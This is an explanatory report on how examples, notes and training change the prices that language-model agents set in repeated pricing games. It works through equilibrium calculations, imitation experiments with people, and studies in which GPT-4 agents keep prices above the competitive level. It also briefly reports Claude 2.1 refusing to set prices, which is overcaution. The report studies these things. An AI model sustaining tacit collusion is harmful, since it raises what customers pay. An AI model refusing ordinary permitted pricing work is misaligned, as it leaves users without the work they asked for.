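# How examples of human or AI play change the choices of language-model agents in repeated economic games

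## The repeated pricing game and the ways to give an agent examples

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a goal and a description of its situation as text. A program then carries out the model's reply as an action, which in a market is usually setting a price. Companies have begun to use such systems. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters of generative AI for pricing.

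A firm can also give its agent examples, which can be written histories of past actions and their results, or single choices. They can come from people or other AI agents. Researchers study the effects of examples in small repeated games because they can calculate what firms would charge if they competed or formed a cartel, and compare the agent's prices with both. The two games they use most are the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game between two firms.

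### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the other player gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S, but if both defect, each gets less than if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

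Repeating a game lets each player respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) dates the first experiment to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that might continue after any round. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it because it can't affect later play. Defecting in the round before it then can't lose them any later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If the game instead has some chance of continuing after every round, there is no known last round to reason back from, and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

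Two kinds of strategy are common in this literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then punishes. The harshest version, the grim trigger, punishes forever, while milder versions return to cooperating after a set number of rounds. In a pricing game, tit-for-tat sets the rival's last price, and a trigger strategy holds a high price until the rival undercuts it.

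### The two-firm pricing game

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set out the version of the pricing game that later work has mostly adopted. They used it to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of how well each price has done in each situation. Fish and her co-authors then had language models play the same game, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) calls it the canonical repeated pricing game.

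Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each period both set a price at once, and every customer buys from one firm, buys from the other, or buys nothing. Firm i's share of the customers is

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/m) / (1 + sum over j of exp((a − p_j)/m))

where p_i is its price, a is the quality of the products and m measures how different they are from each other. The smaller m is, the more customers switch over a small difference in price. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The usual values are a = 2 and m = 0.25, with a cost of 1 per unit, so that firm i's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

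If both firms charge 1.473, then exp((2 − 1.473)/0.25) is 8.23, each firm serves 8.23/(1 + 8.23 + 8.23) = 0.471 of the customers, and each earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. This is the Nash price, at which neither firm can raise its profit in that period by changing its own price alone. A firm that raises its price slightly earns more on each sale but loses customers, and with this demand formula its share q falls at the rate q(1 − q)/m. The gain and loss balance where (p − 1)(1 − q) = m. At 1.473 the left side is 0.473 × 0.529 = 0.250, which equals m.

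An owner of both firms would lose nothing when a customer moved from one product to the other, only when a customer stopped buying altogether. The balance is then (p − 1) × (share of customers who buy nothing) = m. It holds at the monopoly price of 1.925, where 27 per cent of customers buy nothing. Each firm earns 0.337 there, about 50 per cent more than at the Nash price.

Each firm has an incentive to undercut the monopoly price of 1.925. If one firm stays at that price, the other earns the most profit in that period by charging about 1.66.

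| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Best undercut for one period | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| Cut all the way to the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.778 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

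If the firms can choose only between the prices 1.925 and 1.473, the pricing game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T = 0.368 > R = 0.337 > P = 0.223 > S = 0.118. In the full game, a firm can also lower its price by a few cents or follow a rival's cut only part of the way, and much of the evidence about agents depends on such partial responses.

These benchmarks belong to two firms. With four firms and the same demand, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports, the Nash price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05, so a price of 1.47 that is perfectly competitive in one study is well above competition in another. Most studies therefore put prices on a common scale. The price index is

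(average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

and is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. A price above the Nash price is supracompetitive. Some studies, including that of Calvano and his co-authors, build the index from profits, and the two versions can disagree badly. If both firms charge 2.50, the price index is about 2.3, but so many customers have stopped buying that each firm earns only 0.16, less than at the Nash price, and the profit index is about −0.55.

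### How patient the firms must be

Suppose both firms follow the grim trigger: charge 1.925 until someone undercuts, then charge 1.473 for ever. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. One can also read d as the chance that the game goes on for another period. A firm that keeps to the high price earns 0.3375 in every period, worth 0.3375/(1 − d) in total. A firm that undercuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2230 in every period after that, worth 0.4117 + d × 0.2230/(1 − d). Keeping to the high price pays at least as well when

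d ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2230) = 0.0742 / 0.1887 = 0.39

This threshold is low, since a market with a 0.39 chance of continuing after each period lasts fewer than two periods on average. The threat is also credible, because once punishment begins, both firms charge the Nash price and neither could do better by stopping.

The calculation shows that a cartel can hold, but not that learning agents will find one. Calvano and his co-authors set the discount factor d at 0.95 in their main runs, and their algorithms ended with 70 to 90 per cent of the possible gain in profit. When d was lowered to 0.35, just under the threshold, the gain fell to 16 per cent, and the price grid alone could account for roughly 12 points of that. The decline had begun well before d reached the threshold, and profits rose slightly as d fell further, which the theory does not predict. They suspect the upturn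 occurs because the discount factor also affects how fast a Q-learning algorithm updates its table.

Punishment doesn't have to last forever to deter a price cut. Suppose a firm's rival plays tit-for-tat, copying the firm's last price. If the firm cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then goes back to 1.925, it earns 0.41 in the first period and 0.20 in the second, when the rival copies the cut. The total of 0.61 is less than the 0.67 it would have earned by holding its price. So even this simple rule can make the cut unprofitable, whether or not anyone means it as punishment.

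### Why a high price does not show collusion

Tacit collusion means supracompetitive prices that firms keep up without any agreement, because rivals punish a firm that undercuts. The definition is about what firms would do, and the price is only its result. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, puts the reward for keeping the price up and the punishment for cutting it at the centre of the concept, and gives a plain counterexample to the view that high prices are enough: firms could lobby the government for a price floor. Prices would then be supracompetitive with no collusion at all. (He also argues that collusion by autonomous pricing software is lawful in the United States as things stand, since the Sherman Act forbids agreements and the programs make none.)

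With learning agents, the more likely alternative is error. Calvano and his co-authors point to earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak on Q-learning firms that choose quantities. Those firms restricted output, which raises prices, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. An agent without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, so at least that part of the result looks like a failure to learn.

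Language models bring errors of their own. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran several models in the two-firm game, then multiplied every amount of money by ten. This is equivalent to using a smaller currency unit, so every equilibrium, collusive or competitive, keeps the same price index. Yet six of the seven indices they measured changed. The open-weight model Phi-4 went from 0.85, which looks like a fairly successful cartel, to −0.09, slightly below the competitive price. An agent whose index shifts like this is probably following a habit about numbers, not an arrangement with its rival.

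Prices that move together are not enough to show punishment either, because a firm that considers only the current period also lowers its price when its rival does. In the table, the best price for the current period is 1.66 against a rival at 1.925, and 1.473 against a rival at 1.473. So when the rival's price falls by 0.45, the firm's own best price falls by 0.19, about 40 per cent as far. Only a clearly larger response suggests punishment, and the most direct way to look for one is to force an agent to cut its price and watch what the rival does next.

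When examples push an agent's prices up, the agent may have copied a high price, or it may have learned to punish rivals that undercut it. Customers face the same price today in either case, but a copied price lasts only until something prompts the agent to choose another, while a punishing strategy discourages the price cuts that would otherwise end the cartel.

### How a language-model agent plays a round

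At the start of each period, a program writes a prompt for each firm's agent. In Fish and her co-authors' set-up, the prompt contains the goal (to maximise the user's profit in the long run), the cost per unit, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of history with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The model replies with its reasoning and a price. The program then uses the demand formula to calculate sales and profits from both prices, and adds the results to the history for the next prompt. Each run lasts 300 periods.

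The agents do not see the demand formula, so they have to work out from their own history how sales respond to price. This is one reason why bad pricing and collusive pricing can be hard to tell apart. However, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the prompt for the one-shot version of the game gives the agent the full demand and profit formulas. Prompts usually leave out the discount factor. Tran and Yu ask for the highest total profit over all periods and say that the market repeats for many periods, so the experimenter can only infer how patient the agent is.

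A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt has to contain everything the agent knows about the market. Fish and her co-authors therefore have the agent write down its plans and insights at the end of each period and paste these into the next prompt. Tran and Yu limit the note to 60 words. The model's answers are also partly random, so two runs of the same market can end differently, and a single run is weak evidence.

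The prisoner's dilemma works in the same way with shorter texts. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, described the payoffs in words, named the two options F and J to avoid hinting at cooperation, and had models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 play ten rounds with the history in the prompt. GPT-4 played much like a grim trigger. After its opponent defected once, it never cooperated again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. When the prompt added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. These models are now old, and permanent defection is not an error in a game of known length, but one added sentence changed GPT-4's play while the payoffs stayed the same.

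### Three ways to give an agent examples

The added sentence worked through in-context learning, in which text in the prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). Examples can work the same way. A firm can paste into the prompt a record of a market that other agents or people played earlier, or a written strategy that someone drew from such a record. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the prompt. The agent reads the examples alongside its instructions, and may also read a source label, which is a true or false statement of where the examples came from.

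Supervised fine-tuning uses the examples to adjust the model's weights, so they need not appear in the prompt afterwards. Each example pairs a situation with the answer someone gave in it, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log P(answer | situation) over all the examples, where P is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer. This sum does not include profit, so if a record contains a price of 1.90 after a certain history, training makes 1.90 more likely after similar histories, whether that price made or lost money.

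Reinforcement learning uses no recorded answers. The agent generates its own experience: it sets prices against a rival, sees the profits, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. Tran and Yu credit each price with the profit of its own period plus the discounted profits of the periods that follow,

credit at t = profit(t) + g × profit(t+1) + g² × profit(t+2) + …

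where g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later periods count. With g = 0, an undercut to 1.66 gets credit for the 0.41 it earns at once and no blame for the price war it may start. With g near 1 the rival's answer counts, and so the choice of rival becomes a choice about what the agent will learn. The rival may be a copy of the agent itself, an arrangement known as self-play, or a fixed script such as tit-for-tat. Training of this kind can only reinforce what the agent tries. If it never samples a certain price in a certain situation, no reward can attach to that price, whereas a fine-tuning set can contain moves that the model would never have made unprompted.

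In each case, the comparison is with an agent that has no examples. This agent is the model as its developer released it, with its instructions and the running history of its own market, but nothing from any other game. The developer had already trained the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, and then to give replies that people like. Some of that writing is surely about prices and competitors, though Fish and her co-authors note that nobody can yet trace a model's output precisely to particular training documents.

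How do examples change the agent's choices from that baseline, and does it matter whether humans or AI agents produced them? The second question is hard to test because human and AI records usually also differ in their prices and in how players react to a price cut. An agent that simply copies the play will therefore behave differently after each set of records, even if it ignores who played. A clean test has to keep the play the same and change only the source label, or match the two sets of records on everything but their origin. In reinforcement learning there are no records to match, so the question becomes whom the agent trained against.

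Researchers also need to distinguish copying from instruction-following, which means choosing whatever best serves the goal in the prompt. One test is to show an agent examples in which every firm charges 1.925, tell it to maximise its profit, and set it against a rival that always charges 1.925. An agent that imitates the examples will charge 1.925, while one that follows its instructions and has learned how demand works will charge 1.66.

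## What copying successful play does to prices

The agent in that test copies whatever price its examples contain. In practice, someone chooses the examples, and an obvious choice is play that earned high profits. Economists had worked out what this kind of copying does to a market well before anyone used language models to set prices, and the result depends on whose profits the copier compares.

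### Copying the most profitable rival

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied a market in which firms sell the same product and choose how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises. Each period, a firm sees what every firm produced and earned, and copies the output of the one that earned most. Occasionally a firm picks a different output by mistake. If mistakes are very rare, the market in the long run spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If the unit cost is constant, firms make no profit at that price.

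This happens because all firms sell at the same price. As long as that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. The others copy it, so total output rises and the price falls. If the price drops below cost, the largest firm loses the most, so the others copy a smaller one.

The Nash equilibrium does not last when firms copy whichever firm earns the most. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, used a market with four firms, a unit cost of 1 and a price of 100 minus total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8 and earns 392. Suppose one firm expands to 24.75. The price falls from 20.8 to 15.85, and that firm's profit falls to 368, but the other three now earn only 294 each. Because the expanding firm earns the most, the others copy it. Once all four produce 24.75, the price is 1 and no firm makes a profit.

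A firm may instead ignore its rivals' profits and choose its best response to their last total output. Huck and his co-authors prove that this rule leads to the Nash equilibrium, provided that chance prevents some firms from adjusting in each period. Because the two rules lead to different outcomes in the same market, an experiment can distinguish between them.

### The same rule in the pricing game

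Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a wider class of games, including price competition between firms whose products are complements (customers use them together). The products in the two-firm pricing game are substitutes, so it needs a separate calculation. The calculations in this part and the next are original to this report.

Both firms' market shares have the same denominator, which cancels when one compares their profits. The firm that earns more is the one with the higher value of

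(p − 1) × exp(−p/m)

A small increase in price raises the first factor at the proportional rate 1/(p − 1) and lowers the second at the rate 1/m. The two rates are equal when p − 1 = m, which gives a price of 1.25 at the usual m of 0.25. A firm that charges 1.25 earns more than a rival that charges any other price. If each firm copies the price of whichever firm earned more, with occasional mistakes, both end up at 1.25. This is well below the Nash price of 1.473 and corresponds to a price index of −0.49.

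The profits confirm this. If both firms charge 1.473 and one cuts to 1.25, its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.171, but its rival's falls to 0.133, so the rival copies the cut. Both then earn 0.122. If one firm goes back to 1.473, its profit rises slightly, to 0.133, but its rival now earns 0.171, so a firm that copies the higher earner will reverse the increase. A cut below 1.25 doesn't spread either. If one firm charges 1.15 and the other 1.25, the cheaper firm earns 0.088 and the other 0.098. Only mistakes by both firms in the same period could move the market to another price.

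The copying price stays above the cost of 1 because the products differ. At the Nash price, (p − 1)(1 − q) = m, where q is the firm's market share. A firm that compares itself only with its rivals prices as if q were zero, so the copying price is 1 + m = 1.25 however many firms there are. With more firms, each firm's share shrinks and the Nash price falls towards 1.25 (it is 1.33 with four firms).

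### Copying the most profitable market

Now suppose there are many separate two-firm markets, and each pair of firms copies the two prices charged in the market with the highest combined profit. A price change spreads if it raises the combined profit, even if the firm that made it loses money. For example, if one firm raises its price from 1.473 to 1.60, its own profit falls from 0.223 to 0.210, but its rival's profit rises to 0.274. The combined profit rises from 0.446 to 0.484, so firms in other markets copy the two prices.

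This continues until no price change raises the firms' total profit. That happens at 1.925, the monopoly price, which an owner of both firms would also choose. Undercutting doesn't spread from there because a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 raises its own profit to 0.412 but lowers the total from 0.675 to 0.613, so the market drops in the ranking.

But that undercutting firm earns more than any member of a cartel. If firms copied the most profitable single firm in any market, they would copy its price of 1.66. If they looked only at firms in other markets that faced the same rival price as they did, they would copy the one that had found the best response to that price. Prices would then fall from 1.925 to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51 and finally to the Nash price.

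| Whose play firms copy | Price they reach | Price index | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher earner in their own market | 1.25 | −0.49 | 0.122 |
| The best earner among firms elsewhere that face the same rival price | 1.473 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Both firms in the market with the highest combined profit | 1.925 | 1 | 0.337 |

A company could truthfully describe any of these three sets of records as successful play. But an agent that copied the first set would start a price war, while one that copied the third would charge cartel prices, so a description of the examples has to include how they were chosen. The calculations assume that firms only copy, which is not true of people.

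### What people do when they can see their rivals' profits

Huck and his co-authors ran their four-firm market for 40 periods with 120 people, mostly students at Humboldt University in Berlin, and paid them according to their profits. They varied what the subjects knew. Some had a full description of demand and costs, and a calculator that showed the most profitable response to any total output by the others. Some also saw each rival's output and profit after every period, the information they needed to copy successful rivals.

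| Knowledge of demand and costs | Individual rivals' outputs and profits | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Hidden | 82.6 |
| Complete | Visible | 91.6 |
| Partial | Visible | 96.4 |
| None | Hidden | 93.6 |
| None | Visible | 138.9 |

Total output is 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. Among subjects who understood the market, seeing individual rivals moved output almost halfway from the Nash level to the competitive level. When subjects knew only that conditions were constant and the same for everyone, and that more output meant a lower price, average output came close to the competitive prediction. This average excludes one group in which one subject kept producing at or near the maximum and two others gave up and produced nothing. Output in the last row is higher than every prediction. Subjects in that treatment lost money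 in almost all periods, and Huck and his co-authors suspect that some did not understand the situation.

Individual choices show much weaker copying than the theory assumes. A pure copier would close the whole gap between its own output and the most profitable firm's whenever it could adjust. Subjects who had complete information and could see their rivals closed about 11 per cent of that gap on average, compared with 37 per cent of the gap to their best response and 34 per cent of the gap to the others' average output. Copying the most profitable firm had a statistically significant effect on the choices of only 6 of these 24 people. Subjects copied more when they had less other information, closing 44 per cent of the gap to the most profitable firm when their information was partial. A few committed copiers may have been enough to raise everyone's output.

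This runs against the common view in competition policy that firms collude more easily if they can observe each other. For that reason the European Commission often let trade associations publish only industry totals. Huck and his co-authors conclude instead that it would be better to tell all firms their rivals' quantities and profits. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) reports a second experiment, which again found more competition when firms saw each rival's actions and profits than when they saw only averages. But none of the four-firm groups in the first experiment colluded. Earlier experiments with only two firms had produced outputs between the Nash and collusive levels, and in such markets observing the rival might also help firms punish undercutting.

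Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that Vega-Redondo's result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Any outcome in which all firms choose the same output then occurs some of the time in the long run. When they tested this in the laboratory, however, the competitive outcome still predicted people's behaviour fairly well.

### Copying rivals or copying people in other markets

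Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005), in *Imitation*, directly tested whether it matters whom people copy. In their experiment, 162 subjects played a three-firm quantity game for 60 periods. They chose among five actions, labelled a to e, without knowing how these translated into profits. Each subject kept one of three roles throughout but met different opponents in every period. One treatment showed subjects the actions and profits of their direct rivals, another showed those of people with the same role in other groups, and a third showed both.

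The theory predicts that people who copy direct rivals will reach the competitive outcome, with zero profit, and that those who copy people in the same role will reach the Nash equilibrium, with a profit of 900. The second prediction holds for the reason given in the middle row of the table of copying rules above. Someone who departs from the equilibrium earns less than others in the same role, so nobody copies them. No treatment let subjects copy whole groups by their combined profit, so the experiment did not test whether that kind of copying leads to the monopoly price. The experimenters also simulated players who copied the best earner 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random.

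| Whom subjects could see | Predicted profit | Simulated copiers, last 30 periods | People, last 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role in other groups | 900 | 855 | 805 |
| Both | In between | 591 | 691 |
| Direct rivals | 0 | 205 | 605 |

People's profits in the three treatments ranked in the predicted order, and the differences are statistically significant. All three treatments used the same game, payoffs and subject pool, so this is good evidence that the choice of whose play to show has an effect of its own. However, people who saw their direct rivals' play earned about three times as much as the simulated copiers in the same position, so the experiment doesn't confirm the size of the effect in the simulations.

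They did so because they copied only some of the time. In that treatment, subjects played the best action they had just seen in 41 per cent of cases, stayed with a worse one in 18 per cent, and tried an action that nobody in view had played in 33 per cent. Over all treatments, 58 per cent of choices fitted the rule of copying the best earner or staying put, compared with 35 per cent for random play with the same mix of actions. Only about a tenth of subjects followed the rule more than 80 per cent of the time. The larger the gap between the best profit they saw and their own, the more likely subjects were to copy.

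People copied direct rivals more readily than people in their own role, even though they knew that rivals might have had different payoffs, which made someone in the same role the better guide. Apesteguia and colleagues suspect that people are especially tempted to copy someone more successful when they are competing with that person. They concluded in this version that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate. The published version, *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2007), is more cautious and attributes the differences between the theories mainly, but not wholly, to what players can see.

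Copying may also fade with experience. In an experiment that ran much longer than 40 or 60 periods, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that subjects tended to imitate at first but later learned not to.

### Advice and records from earlier players

In these experiments, people saw the last period's results and drew their own conclusions. A predecessor can also leave advice, much as one AI agent can leave a written strategy for the next. Schotter and Sopher (2000), in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, compared the effects of seeing past results and receiving advice. Two players each chose 1 or 2. If both chose 1, the first player got 150 and the second got 50. If both chose 2, the payoffs were reversed. If their choices differed, both got nothing. Each pair played once, then a new pair took over. Players also received half of what their successors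 earned, which gave them a reason to advise well.

In the main experiment, which ran for 81 generations, players could read the full record of earlier play and a private message from their predecessor, which suggested a choice and could include an explanation. Two further lines branched off from generation 52. Players in one still received advice but saw only the previous generation's play, while players in the other saw the full record but received no advice. Players with both advice and the full record coordinated in 47 of the 81 generations, or 58 per cent. Those with advice and the shorter record did about as well. Those without advice coordinated less than a third of the time, compared with the half expected if both players chose by tossing a coin.

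The result is surprising because the advisers knew almost nothing beyond what was in the record. They had played once and read one message from their own predecessor. Players followed the advice about 70 per cent of the time. Schotter and Sopher also paid players to forecast their opponent's choice. In 62 cases the advice conflicted with the best response to the player's own forecast, and players followed the advice in 32 of them. The explanations can hardly account for this, since more than a third of the messages were blank or had nothing to do with the game.

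The record may have failed because each player could find a precedent in it for the outcome they preferred. By generation 52, it contained a long stretch in which both players mostly chose 2 and another in which they often both chose 1. A suggested choice supports only one outcome. But each condition consisted of a single chain of players, in which one odd choice can affect everyone who comes later, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The game also differs from a market in an important way, because once both players expect the same outcome, neither can gain by departing from it. A firm whose predecessor advises it to hold the monopoly price can earn more today by ignoring the advice.

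## Records of earlier play placed in the prompt

A language-model agent in the pricing game starts every period with a record of earlier play and advice from a predecessor. In the design that Fish and colleagues made standard, the record is the market history and the advice is the agent's own notes, which the prompt attributes to "a previous copy of yourself". The agent keeps these notes in two files, one for plans and one for insights. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* uses nearly the same design but replaces the notes with the agent's last pricing strategy.

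All of this text comes from the agent's own market, but the model processes it the same way it would process a record from elsewhere. Experiments that change the text therefore show how a record can affect an agent's choices.

### How agents price in the standard design

Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 agents with two versions of the opening instructions. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One version, the profitability wording, added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other, the undercutting wording, allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data and reminded the agent that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. They ran each version 21 times, giving both firms the same wording. They used the usual prices in a third of the runs and multiplied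 all amounts of money by 3.2 or 10 in the rest, so that the results would not depend on one currency unit.

With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Each firm earned 0.286 on average, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. With the profitability wording, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

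Only the undercutting wording includes a reminder that lower prices lead to more sales, so agents given the profitability wording might have lacked this information. To check, Fish and colleagues asked agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. Agents given either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder apparently lowered prices without giving them new information.

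When the two firms used different wordings, both still charged more than the Nash price. The agent with the profitability wording charged more than its rival and earned less, though it charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

A third wording, based on the undercutting one, told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, impatient firms find it harder to sustain high prices, but the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as with the undercutting wording. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

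In February 2026 they repeated the profitability runs with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, and the average profit was 0.272. Each firm would have earned 0.325 if both had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, firms or periods. Judged by average price, these markets look more like a well-run cartel than they do when judged by profit.

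Fish and colleagues also measured how GPT-4 agents reacted to each other after the first 100 periods. With the profitability wording, an agent's price moved by 0.103 for each unit change in its rival's previous price, and by 0.484 for each unit change in its own previous price. If the rival cut its price permanently, the agent's price would eventually fall by 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or 20 per cent of the cut. With the undercutting wording, it would fall by 3 per cent of the cut. A firm that considers only the current period would lower its price by about 40 per cent of the cut, so the measured response is too weak to show punishment, although Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with rewards and punishments. The agents might still react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the ordinary price movements in these data.

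### Plans implanted from other runs

Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation to test whether an agent's notes affect its prices. They reset a finished run to an earlier point, replaced the agent's notes, and let it choose its price again with the same market history.

The notes came from the original runs, in which the agents had written 88,419 sentences of plans. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues chose three sentences that warned against price wars and implanted each in all 42 runs, for each of the two agents, just before each of periods 2 to 13. This gave 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 new prices to compare with the agents' original prices. Each time, the implanted sentence replaced all the agent's plans, and the agent's insights file was empty.

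They then did the same with four sentences that recommended undercutting the rival, which gave 4,032 prices.

| Implanted sentences | Price change, profitability wording | Price change, undercutting wording | Price change, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the rival | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

Neither row alone isolates the effect of the sentences, because the agents also lost their insights. However, they lost them at the same points in the same runs in both experiments, so the loss can't explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. The difference between the two averages, 0.077 (0.17 on the price index), is therefore a better measure of the effect of the choice of sentence.

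The sentences had more effect when they went against the agent's instructions. Warnings about price wars raised prices most among agents given the undercutting wording, while advice to undercut lowered prices most among agents given the profitability wording. Fish and colleagues conclude that each wording had already inclined the agents towards one of these strategies, even when their notes did not mention that strategy.

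This is good evidence that text taken from another run changes an agent's price. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, because the comparison covers only the first price after each implant, and the agent writes new notes every period. The implanted text was advice, and the record of prices and profits stayed the same. Like Schotter and Sopher's players, the agents responded to a single sentence of advice even though they could also see a record.

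### Three uses of a record

The effect of a record of prices and profits depends on how the agent uses it, because the record contains no advice. The agent can use it to learn how sales respond to price, predict what its rival will do, or copy a price that appears there.

An agent that copies a record of earlier play often makes the same choice as one that uses the record to predict how its rival will respond. Suppose a record shows both firms charging 1.925 in every period. An agent that copies it will charge 1.925, and so will one that expects its rival to punish a price cut. The agent can't learn much about demand from this record, because it shows sales at only one price. It also can't learn whether the rival would punish a price cut, because neither firm made one.

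A record that includes some price cuts makes these agents easier to tell apart. The table gives the price each type of agent would choose if it aimed for long-run profit and correctly interpreted the results it was shown.

| What the record shows | Agent that copies the most common price | Agent that learns from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms always charged 1.925 | 1.925 | Unclear, since there were no cuts |
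| One firm sometimes cut to 1.66, and its rival stayed at 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.66 |
| One firm sometimes cut to 1.66, and its rival then charged 1.473 for three periods | 1.925 | 1.925 |

If the rival ignores the cut, the firm earns 0.412 instead of 0.337. If the rival responds by charging the Nash price for three periods and the firm does the same, the firm earns 0.412 + 3 × 0.223 = 1.08 over the four periods, compared with 1.35 if it had held its price. An agent that charges 1.925 whether or not the rival in the record punished cuts is probably copying the record, while one that undercuts only after seeing a rival ignore cuts is using the record to predict the rival.

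Researchers can also rule out one use of the record. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), agents based on Qwen2.5-7B read their last 30 rounds with the rival's price either shown or hidden. When it is hidden, an agent can still learn about demand from its own sales and copy its own past prices, but it can't follow the rival's prices directly. A single-firm market removes the rival entirely.

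### Learning demand

Fish and colleagues chose their model by testing five candidates as a monopolist in such a market, with three runs each. GPT-4 settled at the most profitable price in every run, and within 100 periods it was almost always earning 99 per cent of the highest possible profit. The other four, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant and Llama 2 13B, never did. Two of Claude 2.1's runs ended because it refused to set prices, and Llama 2's answers did not follow the required format. These models are all old, but the comparison shows that only some models can use a record to find a good price.

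In another test, the researchers erased GPT-4's notes between periods. The record of the last 100 periods stayed in the prompt, and the agent still had to write notes before choosing a price, so it had the same opportunity to reason.

| Notes the agent could read | Runs that settled at the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| Plans and insights | 12 of 12 |
| Plans only | 12 of 12 |
| Insights only | 11 of 12 |
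| Neither | 6 of 12 |

With only the raw record, the agent found the best price in just half the runs. With either set of notes, it nearly always did. The notes may have helped it experiment in an orderly way, for example by recording which price it meant to try next, or saved it from reinterpreting the data every period. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A study of price forecasting found something similar. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast the price of a good for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. They replaced the people with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents. The forecasts themselves determined the price, and there were two kinds of market:

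price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random term

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random term

In the market with the minus sign, high forecasts lead to a low price, as when farmers who expect a high price grow too much. High forecasts raise the price in the other market, as can happen with shares or houses. In both, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 plus the random term.

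The experimenters set the agents' memory to 1, 3 or 5, which determined how many of an agent's earlier messages, including its reasoning, stayed in its prompt. Whatever the setting, every agent saw all past prices and all its own forecasts. With one message, prices among GPT-4 agents did not settle in either kind of market, so the complete numerical record was not enough, as with the monopolists. With three or five, prices settled in both, though slightly above 60 in the market where high forecasts raise the price.

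The equations also provide a way to check whether agents only copied the last price. If every agent forecasts the last price it saw, the price's distance from 60 shrinks to 20/21 of its previous value each period, so about half the initial gap remains after 14 periods. In the market where high forecasts lower the price, GPT-4 agents with three messages settled within 10 to 15 periods, about as fast as people, who took around ten. The agents must have done more than repeat the last price, though they had some help from the instructions, which described the kind of market they were in.

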